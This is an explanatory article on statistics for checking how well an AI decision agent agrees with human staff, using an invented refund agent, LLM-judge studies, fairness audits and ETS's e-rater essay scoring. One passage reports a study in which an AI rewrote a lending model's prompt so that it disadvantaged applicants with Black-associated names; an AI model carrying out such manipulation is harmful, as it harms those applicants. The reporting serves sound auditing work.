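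Collot and colleagues also assume that the correct answers are known. This is partly why they reject kappa, which measures consistency between two sources rather than the accuracy they want to measure. A company that has only its staff's decisions doesn't know which answers are correct.

### Which cases the figure includes

A summary figure also depends on which cases go into it, as a study of 21 AI judges by Norman and colleagues shows. One of its tests was MT-Bench, in which people compare two AI-written answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement rate of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Across all 21 judges, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than the agreement rate, and the researchers conclude that raw agreement overstates the judges' ability by that amount.

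Correcting for chance can't explain a gap that large. With two equally common answers, chance agreement is 0.5, and an agreement rate of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.70. With three equally common answers, as the researchers describe MT-Bench, chance agreement is one third, and the same rate gives a kappa of 0.77.

The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different cases. The researchers exclude comparisons that people called a tie from the agreement rate but appear to include them in kappa. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, allows agreement to be calculated with or without ties. If the agreement expected by chance is a third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to an agreement rate of about 67%. About half of the gap would then come from leaving out ties and half from correcting for chance. On RewardBench, a test with only two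 possible answers, the same judge had an agreement rate of 0.956 and a kappa of 0.898, which is close to what the correction for chance predicts.

Many refund agents can pass a hard case to a person, which is their version of a tie. Suppose an agent escalates 1,000 of 10,000 requests and matches the staff on 98% of the rest. Its agreement rate is 98% for the requests it decided and 88.2% for all requests. The company can report either figure if it states which one it is using. The FDA warns against simply discarding unclear results and suggests calculating the measures twice, counting these results once as positive and once as negative.

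The agreement rate also depends on how difficult the cases are. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B had nearly identical agreement rates, 84.9% and 84.1%. On JudgeBench, where the task is to spot the objectively correct answer, Norman and colleagues measured 96.4% for Gemini and 66.4% for Llama. An agreement rate from a vendor's demonstration, or from another company's refund desk, may not carry over to the buyer's own cases.

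### High agreement doesn't make a comparison safe

Once an AI judge agrees well with people on a small sample, researchers often treat all its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated this practice with groups that did not really differ, so a sound statistical test should have reported a difference only 5% of the time.

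On five-point ratings, false findings were most common when weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.80 and 0.90. They fell to the normal level only above 0.99. On yes-or-no decisions, a higher kappa meant fewer false findings, but at a kappa of 0.81 their rate could still be about 37%. The plain agreement rate was no more reliable. A likely reason is that a judge with a small, steady bias and little random error agrees closely with people, but having so little random error makes the bias look like a real difference.

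Arawjo found the same problem in real data. Six language models scored 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. On a random sample, their average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. A test for differences between topics gave a p-value of 0.00019 for the models' scores and 0.47 for the human scores of the same essays, where values below 0.05 usually count as evidence of a real difference. The models overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. A refund agent that was slightly more generous to one customer group could create a false difference between groups in the same way.

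Arawjo recommends using prediction-powered inference no matter how high the agreement is. This method estimates the judge's errors from a random sample of cases that people have scored, corrects the results and widens the margins of error to match. With this correction, the difference between essay topics disappeared.

### Shared errors

A shared error is a case on which the agent and the staff member agree and both are wrong. FDA notes that "two tests could agree and both be wrong." If 200 of the 7,120 refund requests that both approved were fraudulent, every number in the refund table would be the same, and so would the agreement rate, kappa, the error rates in each direction and balanced accuracy.

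If each request has one right answer, every disagreement contains one error and every shared error contains two. It follows that:

agent's error rate + staff's error rate = disagreement rate + 2 × shared error rate

If the AI and the human disagree on 5% of requests and never make the same error, their error rates add up to 5%. If they also make the same error on another 10% of requests, their error rates add up to 25%. The agreement rate is 95% in both cases.

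The agent and the staff may make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, because the same forged receipt can fool both of them and the agent may have learned some of its mistakes from the staff. If each got 2.5% of requests wrong independently, both would be wrong on only about 6 requests in 10,000.

AI systems also share errors with one another. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had a model judge the same case several times and took the majority verdict. Errors in the repeated votes had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97, where 0 would mean independence, so extra votes added little. One small model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. A majority vote of Jain and colleagues' 14 models rejected only 19.2% of the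 invalid feedback. Letting any four models veto a piece of feedback raised this to 30.9%.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that AI judges may fail in the same ways as the models they check. A company therefore can't count on a second model to find the errors that its agent and staff share. None of these studies measured how often an agent and employees make the same mistake, and the rate probably varies a lot between jobs.

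Rechecking only the disagreements doesn't find shared errors either. Suppose experts review the retailer's 500 disagreements and side with the agent on 200, and the retailer corrects those staff decisions. The agreement rate rises from 95% to 97%. This procedure can never lower the rate, however bad the agent is, because it treats all 9,500 matches as correct. The FDA calls the practice discrepant resolution and tells manufacturers not to use it to estimate accuracy. To find shared errors, experts also need to review some of the matches.

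Shared errors also make the agreement rate a poor target for improving an agent. If a developer teaches the agent to reject 100 of the 200 fraudulent requests and the staff still approve them, the agent has improved, but its agreement rate falls from 95% to 94%.

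## Breaking the disagreements down by customer group

The figures so far combine all 10,000 of the retailer's refund requests. To find out whether the agent keeps making the same mistake with one kind of customer, the retailer has to recalculate the figures for each customer group.

### Why a small segment can fail unnoticed

The overall agreement rate is the average of the segments' rates, weighted by size. If w is a segment's share of all cases and A is the agreement rate within it, then for k segments:

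overall agreement rate = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ

Averaging shrinks the approval gap in the same way. If a segment makes up 8% of requests and its agreement rate falls by 10 points, the overall rate falls by only 0.8 points, and few managers would worry about a drop from 95.0% to 94.2%.

The formula also shows how low the agreement rate in a hidden segment can be. Even if every disagreement fell in one segment, its agreement rate couldn't be lower than 1 − (1 − A)/w, where A is now the overall rate. At 95% overall agreement, the rate could be as low as 37.5% in a segment with 8% of the cases, and as low as zero in a segment with 5% or less.

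A model's accuracy can vary widely between groups. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on riddles that native speakers wrote about their own cultures, usually about 100 per community. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 79.4% overall, but no model solved more than 22% of the riddles in Lumasaba, from Uganda, or Mongondow, from Indonesia. Because the average covers 57 communities, a score of zero in one of them would lower it by less than two points.

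### Splitting the refund requests by account age

Suppose the invented retailer separates requests from accounts less than six months old from all the others.

| Invented refund example | Accounts under six months | All other accounts | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Staff approve | 400 | 6,900 | 7,300 |
| Agent-only approvals | 170 | 150 | 320 |
| Human-only approvals | 10 | 170 | 180 |
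| Agreement rate | 77.5% | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| Approval gap | +20.0 points | −0.2 points | +1.4 points |
| Staff rejections that the agent approves | 42.5% | 6.5% | 11.9% |
| Staff approvals that the agent rejects | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

New accounts make 8% of the requests but produce more than half of the agent-only approvals. The agent would approve 42.5% of the new-account requests that staff reject. Cohen's kappa is 0.55 in this segment, compared with 0.87 overall. The agent rejects the same small share of staff-approved requests in both segments (last row), so it isn't generally worse at handling new accounts. It differs from staff there almost entirely by approving more.

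The overall gap of 1.4 points was some sign of a problem, but the same problem could have left no overall gap. If staff had approved another 140 of the requests the agent rejected from older accounts, the overall gap would have been zero, and the gap among new accounts would still have been 20 points.

### Choosing segments before looking at the results

An analyst who looks through enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance, so the retailer should list the groups it will compare before anyone sees the disagreements. Good candidates are groups for which a mistake would be costly or unlawful, groups that were rare in the cases used to develop the agent, and groups that staff already describe as difficult. Researchers on essay marking, for instance, compare agreement by the writer's first language. The list should also fix each group's boundaries, because trying cut-offs of three,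 six, nine and twelve months and reporting the worst result amounts to testing four groups.

A segment has to be defined by something known before the agent or staff decide. For example, if a segment contained only requests that staff rejected, every disagreement in it would be a request the agent approved, so the agent would appear to lean towards approval however good it was.

Segments can also be too coarse. Nguyen and colleagues found that the share of riddles models solved differed by 5 to 26 percentage points between communities with the same language and script. On average, models solved 28.5% of riddles in simplified Chinese from China and 46.3% of Chinese riddles from Singapore. A retailer that records language but not country could miss a difference of that size. But crossing every field with every other would leave most segments with only a handful of cases.

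### Testing whether a lean is real

For each segment on the list, the analyst calculates the agreement rate and the approval gap, and then checks whether chance could explain the gap. The usual check is McNemar's test. It ignores the matches, which contain no information about direction, and looks only at how the disagreements split. If neither side were more inclined to approve, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. With b agent-only approvals and c human-only approvals, the test statistic is:

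M = (b − c)² / (b + c)

By convention, a lean counts as statistically significant when M is above 3.84 (p < 0.05), meaning a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

For new accounts, M is (170 − 10)² / 180, or 142. For the other accounts, it is 1.25, a value chance could easily produce. For all requests together, it is 39. Someone who tested only the total would see that the agent leans towards approval but would wrongly assume that it does so in both groups.

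McNemar's formula is an approximation and is unreliable below about 25 disagreements. The exact sign test works with any number of them, because it calculates the coin-toss probability directly. Suppose a segment of 40 cases has nine disagreements, eight of them agent-only approvals. Nine tosses have 512 possible outcomes, and 10 of those give at least eight heads. Doubling this to count leans in either direction gives p = 20/512, or 0.039.

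A p-value doesn't show how large the gap is, so the table should also include a margin of error. For a segment of n cases, the 95% margin is roughly:

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The gap for new accounts is 20 points, give or take 3. The gap for the 40-case segment is 17.5 points, give or take 14, so the true gap there could be trivial or serious.

Very small segments can't produce a significant result. Five disagreements that all go the same way give p = 0.06, so it takes at least six. At a disagreement rate of 5%, six disagreements take about 120 cases. A segment of 60 cases would have only about three, so the lack of a significant lean is little evidence that the segment is free of bias. The retailer can mark such segments as unknown and collect more cases from them.

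An agent that makes random errors can appear biased. If staff approve 90% of a segment's requests, about nine in ten random errors will fall on those requests and count as human-only approvals, so McNemar's test would find a lean towards rejection. This can't explain the result for new accounts, because staff approve exactly half of those requests and random errors would split evenly. Staff approve 75% of requests from the other accounts, so random errors would have split the 320 disagreements there into about 80 agent-only and 240 human-only approvals. The actual split was 150 to 170. The near-zero gap therefore hides a mild tendency to approve what staff reject, which also shows in the two error rates, 6.5% and 2.5%.

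These tests assume that the cases are independent. If one customer filed 30 of the requests, or a fraud ring sent the same forged receipt 50 times, there are far fewer independent pieces of evidence than disagreements. The analyst can count each customer once, or estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling customers instead of single requests.

### Correcting for the number of segments

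If the retailer tests 20 segments in which the agent has no lean, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The 40-case segment with p = 0.039 would be weak evidence of a lean if it had the lowest p-value of the 20.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 segments, the threshold is 0.0025, which new accounts pass easily and the 40-case segment fails. But the correction also makes real problems in small segments harder to detect. Even if every disagreement in a segment goes the same way, the segment now needs ten of them to pass, or about 200 cases at a 5% disagreement rate.

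The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it allows some false alarms, but limits their expected share among the flagged segments to about 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The analyst then finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags its segment and all those before it.

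Benjamini–Hochberg is probably the better choice for deciding which segments experts should review, because a false alarm takes a few hours of their time, while a missed problem may harm one group of customers for years. Bonferroni is more appropriate if the company wants to state publicly that its agent treats a particular group differently.

### Searching for segments nobody listed

No list is complete. If nobody at the retailer had thought of account age, the analyst could have searched for it with a decision tree, a simple model that repeatedly splits cases into two groups at the most informative point.

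The tree needs a target to predict. The analyst gives each case a signed disagreement: +1 for an agent-only approval, −1 for a human-only approval and 0 for a match. The average of these numbers in any group is the group's approval gap, so a tree that predicts them is looking for groups with unusual gaps. The procedure is:

1. Divide the cases at random into two halves, keeping all of a customer's requests in the same half.
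2. Fit a tree to the first half, using only fields known before the decision, such as account age, product type, region and claim size.
3. Keep the tree shallow, with at most two or three levels, and require perhaps 100 cases in every final group.
4. Calculate the gap for each final group in the second half, and test it with a correction for the number of groups.

The second half is essential because a tree will always find some groups that seem to differ. It picks the splits with the largest gaps in the first half, and those gaps are partly luck, so they usually shrink when measured again. In the refund example, the second half would contain about 400 requests from new accounts, with about 90 disagreements split roughly 85 to 5, a lean far too strong to be explained by luck.

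Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in this target. To find groups where the agent and staff disagree often but about equally in both directions, the analyst can fit a second tree to a target that is 1 for any disagreement and 0 for a match.

A tree can only use fields that somebody recorded, but the common factor may be in the text of a request or in a photo of a damaged parcel. Slice-discovery methods are designed for such data. They convert each case into a list of numbers that represents its content, group similar cases with high error rates, and try to describe each group in words. In 2022, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tested one such method, Domino, on 1,235 problems involving photographs, medical images and medical recordings, in which they already knew which group a model handled badly. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.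 Newer methods may do better, and refund requests are different from medical images, but failing to find a group is still only weak evidence that none exists.

With less effort, the analyst can give a language model the disagreements from the first half and ask what they have in common. Each answer is a guess, so the analyst should turn it into a definite rule and test it on the second half like any other segment.

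### When groups bring different kinds of cases

Two segments can have different agreement rates because their customers send different requests, even if the agent treats both groups the same way. In another invented example, language plays no part in any decision, and an agent matches staff on 98% of simple returns and 80% of damage claims in both English and Spanish. If damage claims make up 20% of the English requests and 60% of the Spanish ones, the agreement rate is 94.4% in English and 87.2% in Spanish, a gap of 7.2 points.

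To check for this, the analyst reweights one segment to match the other's mix of cases:

adjusted rate = sum over case types of (the type's share in the comparison group × this segment's agreement rate on that type)

If the Spanish cases had the same mix as the English ones, their agreement rate would be 94.4% and the difference would disappear. Spanish-speaking customers still receive more disputed decisions, but the retailer should fix the handling of damage claims rather than the agent's Spanish.

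In real data, reweighting often explains only part of a gap. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to comment on proposed US federal regulations and compared the results with the public's actual comments. Whenever a model and a real commenter made a point about the same thing, another model judged whether they took the same position. The five models agreed with 44% of the points made by labor unions and 54% of those made by everyone else.

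About three quarters of the unions' points concerned safety, compared with 14% for other groups, and the models were less likely to agree with safety arguments whoever made them. When the researchers reweighted the unions' points to match the other groups' mix of arguments, agreement rose from 44% to 49%, so the mix accounts for about half of the gap. On safety arguments alone, the models still agreed less often with unions (41%) than with other groups (46%).

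The other half might reflect a bias against unions, or union positions might be unpopular with everyone. To find out which, the researchers would need to know how often other human commenters agree with unions about the same regulations. They had only six such comparisons, in which people agreed with unions 67% of the time, compared with 75% for commenters overall. They also compared unions' points with comments on other regulations by the same agency, where people agreed with unions 14% of the time and with other groups 23% to 36% of the time. In the main text they conclude that the models side with unions even less than people do, but in an appendix they conclude that the models are no more opposed to unions than other commenters are. The appendix's conclusion is safer, but six comparisons are too few to be sure, and Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run the right test.

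The invented retailer gets its human baseline from a sample of requests that a second staff member also decides, and the sample needs enough cases from each segment. If two staff members agree on only 78% of new-account requests, the agent's 77.5% agreement with staff is unremarkable, but its 20-point gap would still need explaining.

An earlier version of the DOCKET study shows how the mix of cases can make groups appear to differ when they don't. It compared each group's share of the points that the models also made with its share of all comments, and unions seemed to be over-represented by a factor of two to four. But the models made roughly as many points on a regulation with few comments as on one with thousands, so each point in a short list of comments was three to four times as likely to be matched, and unions mostly commented on regulations with short lists. The researchers then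 shuffled the group labels at random among the comments on each regulation, which removes any real difference between groups, and unions still appeared to be over-represented by a factor of 2.75. When they compared each group only with others commenting on the same regulation, every group's ratio was between 0.97 and 1.04.

An analyst at the retailer can run the same check by shuffling account age among requests of the same type and recalculating the gap between new and old accounts. The average gap that remains after many shuffles comes from the mix of request types.

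### Reference decisions also vary between groups

Human judgments may be less reliable in some segments than in others. Nguyen and colleagues had two AI judges mark answers to the riddles and compared their marks with those of native speakers. Across all communities, each judge's kappa with the main human marker was 0.83 or 0.84. By community, kappa ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. These figures overstate agreement because they use the human mark wherever the two judges disagreed.

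Only one person marked the Swahili answers, so there is no way to tell whether the judges or the marker caused the low figure. Native speakers don't always agree with each other. In the 19 communities where a second person re-marked some of the answers, kappa between the two people ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda. The researchers recommend extra review by native speakers wherever the lower end of the margin of error for kappa is below 0.6, and a similar rule would be sensible for a company.

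Dividing the judges' errors by criteria other than customer group was also useful. The judges were lenient towards the strongest models, and both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. Individual judges also rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be to split the disagreements by how polished the customer's letter is and whether the case fits a standard pattern.

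The researchers also tested whether the hardest riddles were hard because of their language. They translated riddles from five of the hardest communities into English and gave both versions to the same five models. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 32.4%, but the same models solved about 69% of riddles from communities whose languages are common online. Translation closed only about a fifth of that gap, so most of the difficulty came from something else, probably the local knowledge that the riddles require.

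### Changing only the group marker

The translation experiment is close to a matched-case test, such as the one in which Worledge and colleagues changed only the defendants' names. Both versions of a case have the same merits, so a consistent difference between the decisions must come from the marker. The test doesn't use human decisions as a reference, so it avoids the problem of unreliable ones.

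The basic measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = pairs in which the two decisions differ / all pairs

In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested how consistently 18 language models grade call-centre employees. They took 3,000 real transcripts and varied 13 details that shouldn't affect the grade, such as the employee's name, formality or past scores. Another model checked that the edits to the conversation hadn't changed its meaning. The 18 models answered yes-or-no questions about the employee's performance, and 5.4% to 13.0% of the answers flipped when these details changed. The figure reached 16.4% when the models saw the employee's past scores. More accurate models weren't reliably fairer, and telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

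Interpreting a flip rate also requires knowing how often the agent changes its answer when the input stays the same, and in which direction the flips go. An agent that contradicts itself on 9% of reruns will have a flip rate of about 9% even for an irrelevant marker. If 80 of 1,000 pairs flip, with 40 going each way, the agent is unstable but doesn't favor either group, whereas a split of 70 to 10 shows a clear preference. The sign test works here as it does for disagreements with staff.

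Comparing more than two groups can make noise look like bias. The best and worst of 20 customer segments, for example, will look far apart even if the agent treats them all alike. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) made this error in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*. They gave language models synthetic profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients under names suggesting six combinations of race and gender. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs, which they took as substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so nearly all of the apparent bias was noise.

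With the correct comparison, Morla and colleagues found a small, consistent effect in four of their hiring tests. Names suggesting white men received the lowest scores in all four, the opposite of what such audits usually find. The effect was at most about a third of the normal variation between repeated calls, and three of the four models came from one provider, so it may not hold for other models. Still, the result is a good reason to test for bias in both directions, not only the expected one.

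A model can favor a group on one measure and disadvantage it on another. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested models from July 2024 on loan applicants who were identical except for their stated race. Minority applicants did worse on average. But in the simplest test, which gave only race and credit score, the small model Mistral 7B offered Black applicants with low scores higher interest rates than white applicants with the same scores, yet was more confident about approving their loans. An auditor who checked only approvals would have concluded that the model favored Black applicants. Someone testing a refund agent should therefore compare decisions, amounts paid, and demands for extra evidence across customer groups.

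A more recent lending study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), tested Google's Gemma 3 model on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Approval rates and confidence were the same for both groups. But the model's internal activity differed by race, and when the researchers strengthened that difference at certain points in the model, nearly all the decisions they tested in one direction reversed. They also showed that another AI, without being told to ask for a biased result, could rewrite the prompt so that the model disadvantaged applicants with Black-associated names. That was a deliberate attack, and ordinary wording changes may do no harm. Still, a company shouldn't assume that an agent that passed a matched-case test will pass again after someone edits its instructions, and rerunning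 the test takes little effort.

At the invented retailer, the tester could take the 800 requests from new accounts, change each account's age to four years and run the agent again. If the agent approves about as many as before, it is not using account age. That would be the desired result if the tester had changed customers' names instead, but staff may have a good reason to consider account age. If they do, the 20-point gap could exist because the agent doesn't use it.

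## A documented case: automated essay scoring

The refund agent's trouble with new accounts is an invented example, but the American testing organization ETS found a similar problem in real scoring. ETS runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. In 2008 it began using a program called e-rater to score GRE essays alongside human raters. The program's average scores closely matched the raters' in almost every group of test-takers, but in one group they were much higher.

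e-rater isn't a language model. It measures features of an essay, such as its organization, vocabulary and grammatical errors, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. ETS sets the weights so that the totals come as close as possible to the scores people gave to earlier essays. Human raters read the whole essay and give it a single score from 1 to 6. GRE test-takers wrote two essays, one taking a position on a general issue (the issue essay) and one criticizing somebody else's argument (the argument essay).

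### Mainland China and Taiwan

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared human and e-rater scores by gender, ethnicity and country. The average scores were almost identical for most groups. Within every US gender and ethnic group, e-rater's score for an issue essay correlated better with a human rater's score than a second human rater's score did.

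Human raters gave Issue essays from mainland China an average score of 3.29, while e-rater gave them 3.74, a difference of 0.45 points. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), a critique of machine scoring, describes the difference as "over a half a point" and gives the figure 0.60. But that figure is in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), not points.

The same difference appeared in newer essays, from 2009 and 2010, which Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups*, used to look for its cause. These are their results for issue essays, by the place where people took the test:

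| Test location | Essays | Raters' average | e-rater's average | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |

The row for Taiwan is the most informative. People there also speak Mandarin, so the language alone can't explain the difference. A general tendency to overrate weak essays can't explain it either, because the raters gave Taiwan's essays an even lower average score than mainland China's.

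These differences barely show up in the overall average. The researchers sampled about 101,000 issue essays, of which 4% came from mainland China, so an extra 0.45 points there raises the overall average by less than 0.02. Fitting the weights also keeps the overall difference close to zero by matching the program's average to the raters', so if the program overrates one group, it has to underrate the others slightly.

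### ETS's acceptance limits

ETS has published the limits it uses to judge an automated scorer. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, list the main ones:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Correlation and weighted kappa between program and rater | At least 0.70 |
| Loss of agreement compared with two human raters | No more than 0.10 |
| Difference in average score, all essays | No more than 0.15 standard deviations |
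| Difference in average score, any subgroup | No more than 0.10 standard deviations |

ETS also checks whether the program's scores relate to other evidence of ability, such as college grades, as the raters' scores do.

On more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007, e-rater's average scores differed from the raters' by 0.01 standard deviations for issue essays and 0.02 for argument essays, far inside the limit. The problem appeared under the stricter limit for subgroups. The difference for test-takers from mainland China was six times that limit on issue essays. The difference for African American test-takers also exceeded it on argument essays, where e-rater scored them up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than the raters did.

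Checking a limit this strict takes a fair number of essays. If the program's scores and the raters' scores correlate at 0.75 and are equally spread out, the difference between their averages on 100 essays has a margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations, so a group that small could pass or fail by chance. Reducing the margin to 0.10 takes about 190 essays.

### Using the program only as a check

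ETS kept e-rater despite these differences, but used it only to check human scores. Under the check-score rule, one rater scored the essay, and if e-rater's score was within half a point of the rater's, the test-taker got the rater's score. Otherwise a second rater scored the essay, and the test-taker got the average of the two human scores. ETS found no subgroup differences of concern under this rule. The rule still saved money, although ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second rater.

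The rule doesn't remove a program's bias completely, because the program's score determines which human scores get a second look. Suppose, with invented figures, that an essay deserves a 3 and the program gives it a 4. Raters give such essays a 3 in 60% of cases, a 2 in 20% and a 4 in 20%. If the first rater gives a 4, the two scores match and the mistake stands. If the first rater gives a 2 or a 3, a second rater reads the essay. The final score averages 3.1, so the program's one-point error shrinks to a tenth of a point in the same direction.

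Averaging the human and e-rater scores gave the most consistent results overall, but it is also the method that would put part of e-rater's error on Chinese essays into people's scores. ETS compared scoring methods on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE twice, checking each method's score from one sitting against the person's score from the other. A single rater came within half a point of that other score 72.9% of the time, a rater with e-rater as a check 75.5%, two raters 76.6%, and a rater averaged with e-rater 77.7%.

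ETS seems to have adopted averaging later. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for combining human and machine scores on the GRE, and according to *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a guide by the test-preparation company PrepScholar, ETS averages the two scores when they closely agree. How much bias reaches the final score then depends on how closely they must agree. For the TOEFL, ETS averaged the scores and called in another rater only when they differed by at least 1.5 points on a five-point scale, according to a passage from the 2012 paper quoted in *A Few More e-rater Notes* on TOEFL Resources, a tutor's blog. The program could therefore raise an essay's score almost 0.75 points above the human rater's without anyone rereading the essay. The difference for Chinese test-takers was smaller on the TOEFL, at 0.25 standard deviations.

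### Was the program wrong, or the raters?

In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) combined statistical analysis with human review to learn whether e-rater, the human raters or both were at fault for the differences.

Ramineni and colleagues describe the method in the earlier account. They first compared groups on the features that e-rater measures. Issue essays from mainland China were longer than average and had more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, but scored higher on organization and vocabulary. The researchers then selected the essays on which e-rater and the human rater differed most, and five expert raters rescored 403 of them: 90 issue essays from mainland China, and 313 argument essays by test-takers from mainland China and Taiwan and by African American test-takers. They concluded that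 e-rater penalized language errors too lightly, gave too much credit for length and occasionally gave too little for content.

The experts also appeared to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A hypothetical essay might deserve a 5 for organization, a 5 for vocabulary and a 2 for grammar. A program that weights the three equally would give it a 4, but a rater who believes that an essay with so many errors can't earn more than a 3 would give it a 3. Both would give a 4 to an essay that deserved a 4 on all three.

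The two methods therefore agree when an essay is about equally good in every respect, and disagree when it is strong in one respect and weak in another. If most groups write mainly essays of the first kind, the two methods' average scores for them will match, and only a group with an unusual combination of strengths and weaknesses will stand out. That would fit what ETS found, though the study offers it as a hypothesis. A refund agent could differ from staff in the same way if it weighed a missing receipt against a customer's good record while staff treated the missing receipt as decisive.

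Perelman's experiments support the point about length. He and three students wrote a program that produces nonsense full of long words, and he submitted 38 of its essays to a practice version of the GRE that used e-rater. Sixteen received the top score of 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long. He also suggests that e-rater overrates Mandarin speakers because it misses many errors with "a" and "the". This may contribute, but if it were the only cause, the result for Taiwan should be the same.

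The other possible cause is shell text, generic sentences that test-takers memorize and fit to almost any topic. Bridgeman and colleagues pointed to coaching schools in mainland China that teach students to memorize long passages, which would explain why Taiwan differs. The memorized sentences are grammatical and well organized, so they raise the e-rater score. According to passages from the 2018 report quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, ETS trained its raters to treat shell text neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. e-rater was not trained to do this and "may be overscoring" these essays.

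Two problems weaken the evidence for this explanation. Bridgeman and colleagues found a smaller difference on argument essays and took that as support, because memorized text should be harder to fit into a critique of a specific argument. But the raters in the 2018 report found shell text especially common in argument essays from China. Both findings could be true if shell text earns fewer points in argument essays, but then the smaller difference would be weak evidence. The experts also reviewed only the essays with the largest differences, so their review can't show whether shell text was less common where the program and the rater agreed. A more direct test would replace the memorized sentences in a sample of essays with ordinary ones of the same length and measure how far e-rater's scores fall.

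If shell text is the cause, the raters were following a rule that ETS had taught them but had not built into the program, so it makes little sense to call the result a mistake in their judgment. People who know what the test is supposed to measure would have to judge whether the rule itself is good.

The problem has since recurred with AI-generated essays. ETS's *AI-Assisted Writing* reports that e-rater scores them higher than human raters do, because the raters also judge reasoning, evidence and the development of ideas.

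### GPT-4o on 13,121 school essays

Language models process text very differently from e-rater, and an early test of one found a difference in the opposite direction. In 2024, ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, described their unpublished draft. On a scale of 1 to 6, the essays averaged 3.7 from human raters and 2.8 from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average scores were about 0.9 points lower than the human raters' for white, Black and Hispanic students, but about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students, who averaged 4.3 from the raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o.

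The researchers didn't know why, but part of the reason may be that Asian American students wrote the best essays in the collection. GPT-4o gave only three 6s, while the raters gave 732, and a scorer that rarely gives top marks takes the most points from the strongest essays. Overall, GPT-4o's average was 76% of the raters'. If it had lowered every group's average by the same proportion, Asian American students would have averaged about 3.25, close to the 3.2 they got. To find out whether the model treated them differently, the researchers would have to compare essays that raters had given the same score. The students lose the extra points whatever the cause, but the remedy differs, because asking the model to use the top of the scale would help only if the cause was how rarely it gave high scores.

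GPT-4o also had no scored examples to learn from, which matters a lot. *Differences between human and AI scoring*, a meta-analysis of English-language tests, found no significant difference between AI and human scores on average, but language models differed from human raters by 1.14 standard deviations, while purpose-built systems differed little. It advises investigating both the AI and the raters when their scores diverge.

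### Equal agreement rates, opposite errors

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, July 2026) shows that even the agreement rate within each group can look fine while the scores are biased in one direction. Gayed fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on 480 human-scored essays, then tested it on 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 from native speakers of each of 11 languages. The public dataset gives only a low, medium or high score band for each essay, so Gayed converted the model's scores into the same bands.

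The model chose the same band as ETS for 77.8% of essays, with a weighted kappa of 0.702, just above ETS's minimum. Agreement by first language ranged from 75.6% for Italian to 79.8% for Turkish. With eleven groups of this size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about four points between the highest and lowest, so an analyst who stopped there would have found no evidence of bias.

The scores themselves did differ by language. Gayed measured how far each language group's scores were from the average for their ETS band. German speakers' essays scored 0.55 standard deviations above that average, and Korean and Japanese speakers' essays scored 0.34 below it. The order of the languages was nearly the same in all three bands.

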